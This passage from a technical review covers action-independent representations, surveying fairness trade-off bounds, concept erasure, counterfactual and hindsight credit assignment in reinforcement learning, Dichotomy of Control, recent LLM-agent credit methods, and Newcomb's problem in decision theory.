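| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
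| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Most of the improvement in parity reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Increasing the weight from 5 to 50 hardly improved parity but added 3.5 points to the overall error. The theorem doesn't explain that increase, because the shares of high earners differ by only 0.197 and the bound is far below the observed errors. The extra error probably comes from the training method.

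### The accuracy-invariance region

*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) plots every possible representation Z as a point on a plane. The axes show how much information Z contains about the target Y and about A. The paper assumes that the encoder's input determines both Y and A. For an agent, this means the encoder can compute which action the agent took.

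When Y and A each have two values, they calculate two corners of the region exactly. If Z is independent of A, it can keep at most

H(Y) − |p₀ − p₁| · H(A)

bits about Y. If Z keeps everything about Y, it must reveal at least I(A;Y) bits about A, and it does so by outputting Y itself.

With C as the target, the running example gives 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 bits at the independent corner. An encoder can reach this value by always reporting C when the action went against the usual pattern, reporting it in a quarter of the cases that fit the pattern, and outputting a blank otherwise. Under either action, it then reports that C is present in 20% of cases and that C is absent in another 20%. Z therefore reveals C in 40% of cases and nothing about it in the others. This encoder needs to see the action, so an agent couldn't use it before acting.

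Zhao and colleagues only partly answer what is possible between the two corners. An encoder can choose at random between two existing encoders and record which one it used, so every point on the straight line between the corners is achievable. Some representations might do better than the line. Any that does worse is provably inferior to an available alternative, so engineers can use the line to detect a poor encoder.

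For the census data, the calculation shows that a representation with no information about gender could keep at most 0.628 bits about income. An ordinary network kept 0.216 bits about income and 0.092 about gender, while an adversarially trained one kept 0.202 bits about income and 0.068 about gender. Both fall far short of the best trade-off calculated. Part of the gap may be unavoidable, because the calculation assumes that the recorded features fully determine a person's income, and census features don't.

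For continuous variables, Zhao and colleagues use explained variance in place of bits. Let ρ be the correlation between Y and A, and let α be the share of the variance in A that Z explains. The largest share of the variance in Y that Z can explain is, after some rearranging,

(ρ√α + √((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)))²

for α between 0 and ρ². This is an upper limit in general, and encoders can reach it if, for example, the features are Gaussian. With a correlation of 0.6, a Z that explains none of the variance in A can explain 64% of the variance in Y. If Z may explain 10% of the variance in A, the figure rises to 90%, so a small leak again recovers most of the loss.

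This result is consistent with the heater example because the encoder there saw only the temperature, whereas here its input also determines A. Zero explained variance is also a weaker requirement than independence, because Z could still reveal how variable the action is.

Sadeghi and colleagues approximate the whole trade-off curve and find the encoders that lie on it. They restrict the encoder to combinations of kernel functions. They measure the dependence between Z and A with a simplified version of HSIC that uses the features in Z directly instead of many functions of them, and they measure the usefulness of Z the same way, with Y in place of A. A formula then gives the best encoder and number of features for each weighting of usefulness against independence, so the method doesn't need an adversary. It also allows one of A and Y to be categorical and the other continuous, which suits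 an agent with a few actions and a continuous utility.

Like LEACE, the simplified measure can miss some kinds of dependence, such as that of the activation that reveals the action only when squared. Sadeghi and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that low-dimensional projections of the data are approximately normal, so the curve is near-optimal only under that assumption.

### Keeping bits that don't help

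*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* shows how to reach the basic limit when the input completely reveals A. Its method requires the groups' data distributions to be permutations of each other, meaning that they contain the same probabilities but attach them to different data points. The encoder then maps each group's points one-to-one onto a common set of outputs.

Suppose a car always brakes in situations 1 and 2 and accelerates in situations 3 and 4, and all four are equally likely. The encoder can output "a" for situations 1 and 3 and "b" for situations 2 and 4. This output, Z, is independent of the action and keeps one of the two bits about the situation, which is the most an action-independent representation can keep here.

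This representation would be useless to a value estimator. From the car's records, the estimator would learn the value of braking at "a" from situation 1 and the value of accelerating at "a" from situation 3. Its estimate for accelerating in situation 1 would therefore be the result from situation 3. The method suits its original purpose of hiding a concept while preserving as much of the data as possible, but comparing actions requires Z to mean the same thing under each action.

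If the distributions don't match, the paper's encoder uses some randomness to map them to a common distribution, which still guarantees independence but loses more information. In tests on synthetic data, this method removed the concept completely, and it reached the limit when the distributions matched. LEACE and another linear method left much of the concept behind, while two nonlinear methods removed it along with most of the other information. On GPT-4 text embeddings, where the distributions had to be estimated, the new method's output revealed less about religion than that of the nonlinear methods and kept a similar amount of other information.

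Combining many cases can also preserve information of little use. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* shows that an encoder working on enough independent cases at once can keep a substantial amount of information while revealing almost nothing about A. In the running example, an encoder could report whether C was present in an even number of the last ten cases. This report contains a full bit about the ten cases and less than 0.00003 bits about the ten actions, but on its own it gives no information about whether C was present in any particular case.

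### The cost to a competent agent

How much an agent has to discard depends on how closely its actions follow the fact in question. Suppose C is present half the time, and the agent's action matches C (action 1 when C is present, action 0 when it is absent) with the probability in the left column:

| Probability that the action matches C | Basic limit H(C\|A) | Most an encoder can keep if it sees C and the action | Most it can keep if it sees only C | Least possible sum of error rates |
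|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 bits | 0.8 bits | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 bits | 0.4 bits | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 bits | 0.1 bits | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent's action depends on C at all, an encoder that sees only C must discard all information about C to keep its representation independent of the action. At a probability of 0.6, however, C contains only 0.03 bits of information about the action, so an encoder allowed to reveal that much can keep all of C.

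In the running example, the agent gains nothing by responding to C. But a competent agent responds mainly to facts that determine which action is better, as when a driver brakes for a pedestrian. Making a representation independent of the agent's action removes those facts most thoroughly.

Suppose that matching C has a utility of 1 and failing to match it has a utility of 0. An agent that matches C in 95% of cases records its experience, and an engineer trains an encoder on the records until Z is independent of the recorded actions. A new policy that chooses from Z alone in effect predicts C, so by Zhao and Gordon's bound, its error rates in the two groups of records add up to at least 0.9. The groups are equally large, so the new policy fails to match C in at least 45% of cases, compared with 5% for the old policy. If the old policy had matched C in only 60% of cases, the bound would allow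 the new one to match C in up to 90%.

These figures are the best any encoder could achieve, even if it is given the recorded action. If the encoder is given only C, the new policy is right half the time, no matter how good the old policy was.

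## Can an agent use what it learns after acting to judge its other options?

An agent can use what it learns after acting to judge its options more precisely, as long as that information doesn't reveal which action it took. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) builds this condition into a learning method by training a summary of this information to be independent of the agent's action. That makes it the closest existing version of the proposal, although it corrects for luck and not for confounding.

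### Separating skill from luck

Mesnard and colleagues give the example of Alice, who plays soccer with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. Many learning algorithms would make all of Alice's actions more likely because a win followed them. Before the game, Alice didn't know how good Megan was and would have put the chance of winning at 50%. Afterwards she knows that a team with Megan usually wins, so she can learn little about her own play from the win. Alice can safely take Megan's skill into account because her own actions had no effect on it.

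The method belongs to a family called policy gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly. After each action, the program computes an advantage, which is the utility that followed minus a baseline. The usual baseline V(X) is the average utility in situation X, where X includes everything the agent has observed so far. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The average update is

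E[S · (U − V(X))]

where S is the gradient of log π(A|X), the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make the chosen action more likely.

A variant of the running example shows how much luck can obscure the effect of an action. The agent picks its action with a fair coin and finds out afterwards whether the hidden condition C was present. The ordinary baseline is −4.5. A baseline that uses C is −9.5 when C is present and 0.5 when it is absent.

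| Case | Utility | Ordinary advantage | Advantage with C in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| C present, action 1 | −9 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| C present, action 0 | −10 | −5.5 | −0.5 |
| C absent, action 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| C absent, action 0 | 0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

Action 1 has an average advantage of 0.5 in both columns, but the ordinary advantage mostly reflects C. When the baseline includes C, the advantage shows which action is better in every case, and its mean square falls from 25.25 to 0.25.

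### The theorems

Counterfactual credit assignment replaces V(X) with V(X,Φ), where Φ is a hindsight statistic computed after the action. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the average update stays the same if Φ is independent of the action given X. For any fixed X and Φ, the baseline is a constant, so it contributes nothing on average if S averages zero:

Σ_a P(a|X,Φ) · ∇log π(a|X) = Σ_a π(a|X) · ∇log π(a|X) = Σ_a ∇π(a|X) = 0

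The first step uses independence to replace P(a|X,Φ) with the policy's probability. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, so any changes to them add up to 0.

They also prove that the mean squared advantage is never larger than with the ordinary baseline, because the best prediction of utility from X and Φ can't be worse than the best prediction from X alone. The variance of the update also depends on S, so a smaller mean squared advantage doesn't guarantee a less noisy update. They show that the extra variance from using an estimated advantage is at most a constant times the extra variance of the advantage itself.

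A hindsight statistic has to be independent of the action only conditional on X. In the tickle-defence example, C is therefore a valid hindsight statistic if X includes the urge, but not if X omits it, because C then still predicts the action.

An independent Φ, like balanced features, can't correct the biased values of −7 and −2. An agent whose policy depends only on X doesn't have this bias, and hindsight helps it only by making its estimates more precise.

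Mesnard and colleagues also derive an update for all the actions at once. It uses Q(X,Φ,a), the average utility of action a given the situation X and the hindsight statistic Φ. In the coin-toss variant, an agent that took action 1 and then learned that C was present could use Q to score action 0 at −10. Under a further assumption called faithfulness, Q(X,Φ,a) equals the average counterfactual utility across cases with that value of Φ. However, all their experiments use the simpler update, which changes the probability of the chosen action and affects the others only because probabilities must add up to 1.

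### The four losses

People can sometimes choose the hindsight information by hand. In a game with several players, for example, the baseline can include the moves the others made at the same time. This requires access to the information and certainty that the agent's action didn't affect it. Counterfactual credit assignment learns Φ instead, using a hindsight network that reads the whole episode, either backwards step by step or with an attention mechanism. Training combines four losses:

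- The baseline loss, (U − V(X,Φ))², trains Φ to predict utility.
- The classifier loss, −log h(A|X,Φ), trains an action classifier h to work out from X and Φ which action the agent took.
- The independence loss, Σ_a π(a|X) · [log π(a|X) − log h(a|X,Φ)], trains the hindsight network to make Φ useless to the classifier.
- The policy loss, −log π(A|X) · (U − V(X,Φ)), trains the policy and treats the advantage as a fixed number.

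Of the four losses, only the classifier loss changes the classifier. The setup resembles adversarial training in fairness research, but it is more convenient because the program's policy is known, which gives the exact probabilities the classifier should output if Φ contains no information about the action.

The baseline and independence losses conflict. In the coin-toss variant, the mean squared error is 0.25 when Φ contains only C and zero when Φ also contains the action. Minimising the baseline loss alone therefore favours the second Φ, even though it is invalid.

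### When information about the action leaks

If Φ reveals both C and the action, the baseline equals the utility in every case. The advantage is then always zero, and the agent stops learning. In effect, the agent attributes everything to chance, including the results of its own action. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness.

A partial leak weakens the learning signal. Suppose Φ contains C and a guess at the action that is correct with probability q. In the coin-toss variant, the average advantage of action 1 is then 2q(1 − q):

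| Probability that the guess is correct | Information about the action | Average advantage of action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 bits | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 bit | 0 |

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which concerns language-model agents that gather evidence, points out that an inaccurate baseline that depends on the action can reverse the direction of training. If action 1 is really better than action 0 by one unit, but the baseline is two units higher after action 1, the agent will learn to avoid action 1.

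Leaks matter most when there is little noise. If C lowered utility by only 0.1, removing its influence would hardly make the estimates more precise. The main thing left for Φ to predict would be the effect of the action, which it must not contain, so any remaining leak would do harm with almost no gain in precision to offset it.

### Sampling the noise from a model

Mesnard and colleagues describe a second way to obtain an independent Φ, without a classifier. The program learns a model in which the outcome Y depends on the situation X, the action and a noise variable ε, which is assumed to be independent of the action given X. Once Y is known, the program computes the posterior, which is the probability of each possible value of ε given X, the action and Y. It then draws one value from the posterior and uses it as Φ.

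A single value drawn from the posterior is independent of the action, even though the posterior itself isn't. Suppose a company drills at half of its sites, chosen at random, and half of all sites have oil. Drilling reveals whether there is oil, so the posterior probability of oil becomes 0 or 1, while at undrilled sites it stays at one half. Anyone who saw the posterior could therefore tell whether the company had drilled. But a single draw from it is "oil" half the time in either case. Two draws from the same posterior would together depend on the action, because they always agree after drilling and agree only half the time otherwise.

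The proof averages over the outcomes:

P(ε, a|X) = Σ_y P(a, y|X) · P(ε|X, a, y) = Σ_y P(ε, a, y|X) = P(ε|X) · π(a|X)

The last step uses the model's assumption that the noise and the action are independent before anyone sees the outcome. The program can also average the baseline over the posterior. This average may reveal the action, but it is uncorrelated with the action, which is enough to keep the update unbiased. Both results require a perfect model and an exact posterior, so the hard part becomes modelling the world rather than removing information about the action.

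### Experiments with counterfactual credit assignment

In the first experiment, the agent sees a number between −10 and 10 and has to choose the same number. Its reward is minus the squared difference between the two, plus random noise. It also receives a feedback vector that mixes information about the number, the action and the noise. The hindsight network has to extract the noise from this vector and leave out the action.

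Ordinary policy gradient did much worse as the noise increased, while counterfactual credit assignment was mostly unaffected. At very low noise, counterfactual credit assignment did worse because Φ wasn't perfectly independent of the action. Reducing the weight on the independence loss also made it perform much worse, which supports this explanation. In a version with several agents, where the other agents' choices served as noise, the method learned faster and did better than ordinary policy gradient but never reached the optimal policy.

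The key-to-door tasks test whether an agent can connect an action to a small, delayed reward. In the first room, the agent can pick up a key, which gives no immediate reward. In the second, it can collect ten apples, and in the third, it can open a door for a reward of 1 if it has the key. In the high-variance version, the apples in an episode are either all worth 1 or all worth 10, so an agent that collects them all gets either 10 or 100.

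Mesnard and colleagues calculate the advantages for an agent that always collects every apple but has not yet learned to use the key. Its ordinary baseline is 55.

| | Apples worth 10 | Apples worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advantage, key and door | 46 | −44 |
| Ordinary advantage, no key | 45 | −45 |
| Hindsight advantage, key and door | 1 | 1 |
| Hindsight advantage, no key | 0 | 0 |

The key is worth one unit, but the value of the apples shifts the ordinary advantage by 90. A hindsight statistic that includes the value of an apple removes this shift, and that value does not depend on the agent's actions.

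On this task, the ordinary actor-critic, a policy gradient method with a learned baseline, needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. Counterfactual credit assignment learned to do so quickly and consistently. Its attention mechanism put most of its weight on the steps just after the agent picked up an apple and very little on the door. In the low-variance version, where every apple is worth 1, both methods solved the task perfectly, so the loss of performance at low noise in the first experiment is not inevitable.

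The last experiment mixes up to six tasks within each episode of 140 steps. In each task, the agent picks one of two coloured boxes in one room and receives a reward in a later room if it picked correctly. The agent visits the rooms of different tasks in a random, interleaved order. Two of the tasks have rewards of 80 and 100, and the other four have rewards between 2 and 10. Counterfactual credit assignment solved all the tasks in fewer than 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, the actor-critic reliably solved only the two with large rewards.

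These results are strong evidence that hindsight helps when unrelated events dominate the reward. They come from small simulated environments that the researchers designed to have this problem, so they don't show how often it limits agents elsewhere.

### Reweighting instead of independence

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, make the opposite use of information about the action. Their method learns the hindsight probability h(a|x,y), which is the probability that the agent took action a in situation x given that it later reached state y. It compares this with the policy's probability for the same action. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, the value of an action is

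Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + E[Σ_k (h(a|x,X_k) / π(a|x)) · R_k]

Here r(x,a) is the immediate reward, and R_k is the reward in the later state X_k. The average is over all the agent's episodes under its normal policy, including those in which it took an action other than a, so a single episode can update the estimates for all its options.

For example, suppose action 1 leads to a good state 90% of the time and action 0 leads there 10% of the time, and the agent takes them equally often. The good state has a reward of 10, and the other state has none. An agent that reaches the good state took action 1 with probability 0.9, so the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for action 1 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for action 0. The reward of 10 counts as 18 towards action 1 and 2 towards action 0. The agent reaches the good state half the time, so the averages are 9 and 1, which are the correct values.

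If a later state provides no information about the action, the ratio is 1 for every option and the reward doesn't affect the comparison. Counterfactual credit assignment requires a ratio of 1 for its summary and uses that summary to measure luck, whereas hindsight credit assignment uses ratios other than 1 to find out what the action influenced. Mesnard and colleagues derive both methods from a general formula that allows any summary Φ and multiplies the baseline by π(A|X)/P(A|X,Φ), which equals 1 when Φ is independent of the action.

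Reweighting avoids the conflict between losses, but it depends on an accurate hindsight probability and doesn't guarantee lower variance. Harutyunyan and colleagues also propose a version that uses the total return in place of a later state. This version requires every return to be possible under every action. The running example doesn't meet this requirement, because a return of −9 occurs only after action 1.

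In their tests on three small tasks, the state version learned faster than ordinary policy gradient when the agent seldom tried a useful shortcut. It failed on a task that hid the state from the agent, but the return version still worked there. On the key-to-door tasks, Mesnard and colleagues found both versions worse than counterfactual credit assignment, even at low variance. A likely reason, which Schubert (2022) identified in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, is that the hindsight probability depends on the policy, and the learned estimate couldn't keep up as the policy changed. With a perfect hindsight probability, the method significantly outperformed the baseline on all his tasks.

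### The reverse constraint

Some agents use hindsight to choose actions as well as to evaluate them. A return-conditioned policy, such as a Decision Transformer, learns from recorded episodes to predict each action from the situation and the total reward that followed, called the return. A user then specifies a high return, and the policy produces the actions that preceded such returns in the data.

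*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) shows how this fails when rewards depend on luck. Action 1 has a 1% chance of a reward of 100 and otherwise brings nothing. Action 2 always brings 10. Every recorded episode with a return of 100 began with action 1, so a policy conditioned on a return of 100 will always choose action 1. The policy can repeat the action but can't control whether the reward follows, so its average return is 0.01 × 100 = 1, a tenth of what action 2 would bring.

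Dichotomy of Control replaces the requested return with a learned representation Z of the episode. Z may contain information about the agent's actions, but it may not contain information about luck. The two methods therefore impose opposite constraints:

- Counterfactual credit assignment: I(Φ; A | X) = 0
- Dichotomy of Control: I(Z; next reward | history, A) = 0 and I(Z; next state | history, A) = 0

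The history here includes the current state. The constraints differ because the summaries have different uses. Φ should contain what the agent couldn't control, because the program subtracts it from the result as a baseline. The policy has to carry out Z as an instruction, so Z should contain only what the agent can control.

In the example, Z can record whether the agent took action 1 or action 2. It can't distinguish the lucky episodes with action 1 from the unlucky ones, because that would reveal the next reward. The average return is therefore 1 when Z records action 1 and 10 when it records action 2. To act, the program samples many values of Z, estimates the return for each, and gives the policy the value with the highest estimate, which here leads to action 2.

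Yang and colleagues prove that the return predicted for Z equals the average return the policy will get. The proof assumes exact constraints, perfect learning, and data in which rewards and next states depend on the history and action as they do in the real environment. The last assumption rules out a hidden confounder. If C affected both the recorded actions and the rewards, as in the original running example, the predictions would again be −7 and −2.

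"Dichotomy of Control" compares its method with Decision Transformers and with a variational autoencoder that limits all information about the future, whether or not the agent controls it. In the simplest test, the better of two slot-machine arms pays out with probability 1 − p, but the agent in the training data pulled it with probability only p. The other arm pays out with probability p. If p is 0.1, the two arms account for equal numbers of wins in the data, so a policy conditioned on winning pulls each arm half the time and wins 50% of its games. The paper's method came close to the best possible rate, 90%, and was also nearly optimal for the other values of p.

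On FrozenLake, a game in which the agent slips on ice, the three methods performed similarly when the recorded play was good. When half the recorded actions were random, Dichotomy of Control did better at every level of slipperiness. At 70% random actions, the other two methods did little better than imitating the data, while Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy. In simulated robot tasks with added noise, Dichotomy of Control and the autoencoder generally did better than Decision Transformers, and Dichotomy of Control's advantage was clearest on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Dichotomy of Control still has difficulty combining the good parts of different mediocre episodes.

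According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that conditioning on success finds an optimal policy only under strong assumptions, including an almost deterministic environment. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes the tendency to count on luck to a mismatch between how success is defined and the actual objective. For example, a return of 100 is a poor definition of success when the objective is a high average return.

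When the two match, conditioning on success improves the policy, though sometimes only slightly. The slot-machine test fits this account. The recorded agent won 18% of its games and the conditioned policy wins 50%, which is much better but still far from optimal. Conditioning again on the new policy's wins would lead it to pull the better arm 90% of the time. Repeated retraining similarly improved the card player described by Douglas and colleagues.

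### Where these methods stand in 2026

Recent methods mostly avoid training a summary to be independent of the action. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) tested counterfactual credit assignment on a version of its own number-matching task. Under heavy noise, the method did better than ordinary policy gradient, but its results varied widely between runs. Kim and colleagues suspect that balancing the policy against the independence loss makes training unstable.

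An alternative is a counterfactual world model, which takes a recorded episode and predicts how it would have changed under another action with the same noise. The program compares the actual return with the average return predicted across several of these counterfactual episodes. This is close to the generative variant, and the update is likewise unbiased if the counterfactual predictions are exact. If they aren't, the model's error sets an upper limit on the bias.

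Kim and colleagues also calculate when sharing the noise is guaranteed to give lower variance than simulating each alternative independently. With four episodes per comparison, this guarantee requires the standard deviation due to luck to be at least 3.8 times a measure of how much the effects of actions vary with the noise. Hindsight is therefore most reliable when luck raises or lowers the results of all actions together, as C does in the running example.

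In a version of the number-matching task with several agents, their method with a real simulator did worse than counterfactual credit assignment given the same number of interactions, because each comparison needed many simulated episodes. With a learned counterfactual model, their method needed fewer interactions and did better than counterfactual credit assignment. They also tested it on a game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. Agents using a learned counterfactual model hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents using an ordinary learned model, although the 7.9% figure varied greatly between runs. This comparison didn't include counterfactual credit assignment.

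*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the reweighting approach to language-model agents. GRPO, a common training method, compares several attempts at a task and gives every step in an attempt the same credit. The new method adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and measures how probable each earlier action is given that outcome. Actions with above-average probability get more credit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The ratio used to assign credit is only an approximation, because it compares each action's probability with the episode average instead of the policy's original probability for that action. The gains therefore don't show that the model's hindsight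 probabilities are accurate.

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating hindsight probabilities in tasks where each action has a predictable result and only success is rewarded. In these tasks, the ratio for an action is the probability of success from the next state divided by the probability of success from the current one. An action that raises the chance of success from 40% to 60% has a ratio of 1.5. GraphHCA estimates these probabilities by combining many attempts into one graph of states. It improved success on ALFWorld by up to 24.6 percentage points over GRPO and by up to 4.7 points over the best competing method that credits individual steps. Its exact formula doesn't apply when luck affects what happens next, which is where counterfactual credit assignment was most useful.

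*Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) returns to a decision that resembles one from a successful attempt, tries the successful action there, and compares the two continuations. This produces real evidence about another option but requires more attempts. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains cooperating agents, each with its own counterfactual baseline, and proves that the update is unbiased if each agent's baseline is independent of that agent's actions. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* restricts the baseline to what happened before the action. This prevents information about the action from leaking into the baseline, but the baseline then can't account for luck that becomes apparent only later, such as Megan's skill.

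## Which facts should be held fixed when the action is varied?

To judge an option it didn't take, an agent has to change the action in its model of what happened and hold other facts fixed. Statistical independence from the action isn't enough to determine which facts those are, because many representations meet that requirement and fit the recorded data equally well but imply different outcomes for the other actions. Choosing between these representations requires an assumption about what depends on the action, and decision theorists have argued over that assumption since 1969.

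### Many representations pass the same test

An encoder that sees both the action and the outcome can always find a representation that is independent of the action. The functional representation lemma guarantees this. As Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, state it, any two random variables allow a third that is independent of one of them and, together with it, determines the other. For an action A and an outcome Y, there is always a Z such that

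I(Z;A) = 0 and Y = g(A, Z)

for some function g.

For an agent with a few possible actions, a simple construction proves this. For every recorded case, the encoder writes a list with one outcome for each action. It enters the real outcome for the action the agent took, and fills each of the other places with a random draw from the outcomes recorded for that place's action. With two actions, the probability of a list (w₀, w₁) is

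P(Y=w₀|A=0) · P(Y=w₁|A=1)

whichever action the agent took, so the list is independent of the action. The list and the action together determine the outcome, because the outcome is the entry in the action's place.

*Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* (Coban, Shkel and Telatar, 2026) shows that any Z satisfying the lemma can be rewritten as a list of this kind that is just as informative about the outcome. The data determine how often each outcome appears in each position, but not which entries appear together. Such a list looks like a record of counterfactual values, but its entries for the untaken actions may be entirely made up.

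A guessing game gives the smallest example. An agent guesses heads (A = 1) or tails (A = 0) and wins (Y = 1) half the time, whatever it guesses. Two formulas fit these records, with Z a fair coin in both:

- Y = Z, so the guess has no influence on the result.
- Y = Z xor A, which is 1 when Z and A differ, so changing the guess always changes the result.

After a win, the other guess would also have won if Y = Z, and would have lost if Y = Z xor A. An experiment that assigned the guesses at random couldn't distinguish the two formulas, because both predict that each guess wins half the time. The random-draw construction gives a third answer, that the other guess would have won with probability ½. Li and El Gamal's construction happens to agree with Y = Z. It gives each possible outcome a random waiting time, divides that time by the outcome's probability under the action, and selects the outcome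 with the smallest result. Both guesses have the same waiting times and probabilities, so they get the same outcome.

Choosing the Z that is most informative about the outcome would break the tie, but not always correctly. In the guessing game, this rule selects Y = Z, where Z carries one bit about the outcome, over Y = Z xor A, where Z carries none. It would make the same selection even if the agent were really guessing a coin toss and the guess decided every game.

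Mesnard and colleagues, who take the guessing game from Judea Pearl, argue that a wrong counterfactual does no harm to an agent that only wants the best average result. All the candidate models give the same averages and so lead to the same policy, but some give noisier estimates than others. In a medical example, a treatment cures two thirds of patients and one third recover without it. In one model, a third of patients always recover, a third recover only with treatment, and a third never recover. In the other, treatment cures two thirds and prevents the other third from recovering. The average effect is one third in both, but the mean square of the estimated individual effects is 1/6 in the first model and 1 in the second. Mesnard and colleagues would use the less noisy model whether or not its counterfactuals are true. This is reasonable for training a policy, but not for deciding whether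 treatment helped a particular patient. It also assumes that the averages are correct, which they are not when the action and the outcome share a hidden cause.

### States and acts in decision theory

Decision theorists met the same problem when dividing the world into states. In the method that Leonard Savage made standard with *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), an agent lists the possible states of the world, works out what each act would bring in each state, and averages the results, weighted by the probability of each state. The weights are the same for every act, so the states must be independent of the acts.

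The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* shows what goes wrong when the facts held fixed depend on the action. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam, and takes "I will pass" and "I will fail" as her states. Passing is worth 5 to her if she didn't study and 1 if she did, and failing is worth −2 if she didn't study and −8 if she did. Not studying is better in both states, so she decides not to study. Her mistake is to ignore that her probability of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't.

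Richard Jeffrey dropped the requirement of independence. He weighted each state by its probability given the act:

Σ_s P(s|a) · U(a,s)

This gives 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying. The formula gives the conditional value, E[U|A=a], however the world is divided into states, as long as a state and an act together determine everything the agent cares about. If the states are statistically independent of the act, Savage's formula also gives the conditional value, just as adjusting for an action-independent Z does.

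David Lewis instead required states to be causally independent of the agent's acts. His states are dependency hypotheses, each specifying in full how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what it does. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, explains that if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would bring, a dependency hypothesis can be a list of those outcomes. Where chance is involved, the list gives the chances each act would give the possible outcomes.

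Lewis's lists have the same form as those in the functional representation lemma, but one of Lewis's has to describe what each act really would bring, and which one is true may be correlated with the act. A list from the lemma need not be true, but it has to be uncorrelated with the act.

### Newcomb's problem

The two kinds of independence lead to opposite choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The day before, a predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* uses a version in which the forecast is correct with probability 0.99 whichever option the agent takes.

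One way to divide the world is by whether the predictor is right:

| | Predictor right (0.99) | Predictor wrong (0.01) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

Another is by whether the opaque box is full, which has some probability p:

| | Box full (p) | Box empty (1 − p) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 × p |
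| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |

Whether the predictor is right is statistically independent of the act, and holding it fixed makes taking one box better by $979,000. Whether the box is full is causally independent of the act, because the money was in place a day earlier, and holding it fixed makes taking both better by $1,000 for every p. The contents of the box are still strongly correlated with the act. If the agent takes each option half the time, they carry 0.92 bits of information about its choice, while whether the predictor is right carries none. An encoder trained to produce a representation independent of the action would therefore discard the contents of the box and could keep the predictor's success. Holding fixed the statistically independent fact leads to the same choice as evidential decision theory.

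Lewis recognised that his formula gives different results depending on how possibilities are divided into states. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if each state groups possibilities with the same utility, every act gets the same expected utility. An agent that used "I end up with $1,000,000" as a state would treat the result as settled before choosing. Using the formula Y = Z would be the same error if the guess affects the result.

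Lewis allowed only dependency hypotheses as states. Other causal theorists replace P(s) with the probability that the state would hold if the agent performed the act. If the box is full, the predictor would be right if the agent took one box and wrong if it took both, so the predictor's success depends on the act. With these probabilities, the first table also favours taking both boxes by $1,000. In the online discussion *Decision theory and partition dependence*, one contributor calls the difference between the two repairs cosmetic, since each needs the same causal information. That seems correct, because no formula can determine from the statistics alone which of the two tables to use.

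### What each theory holds fixed

Evidential decision theory doesn't require an agent to hold any facts fixed. The agent asks what it should expect if it learns that it will perform an act. The theory's defenders argue for taking one box on the grounds that people who do so nearly always leave with a million dollars. Brian Skyrms objects that the theory can require an agent to pay to remain ignorant. Suppose the predictor will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays $100,000. An agent that sees the contents will take both boxes whatever it sees, because its act is no longer evidence about them. If the predictor foresees this as reliably as it foresees other choices, the agent can expect $11,000 if it refuses to pay, and $890,000 if it pays and takes one box.

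Under causal decision theory, an agent holds fixed everything that its act doesn't causally influence. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes whether it was full or empty, and the agent can know this without hearing from her. When critics point out that people who take one box end up richer, causal theorists reply that business class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but not because of their tickets. They can accept that it would be rational to become disposed to take one box before the predictor makes its forecast, but they deny that this makes it rational to leave $1,000 behind afterwards.

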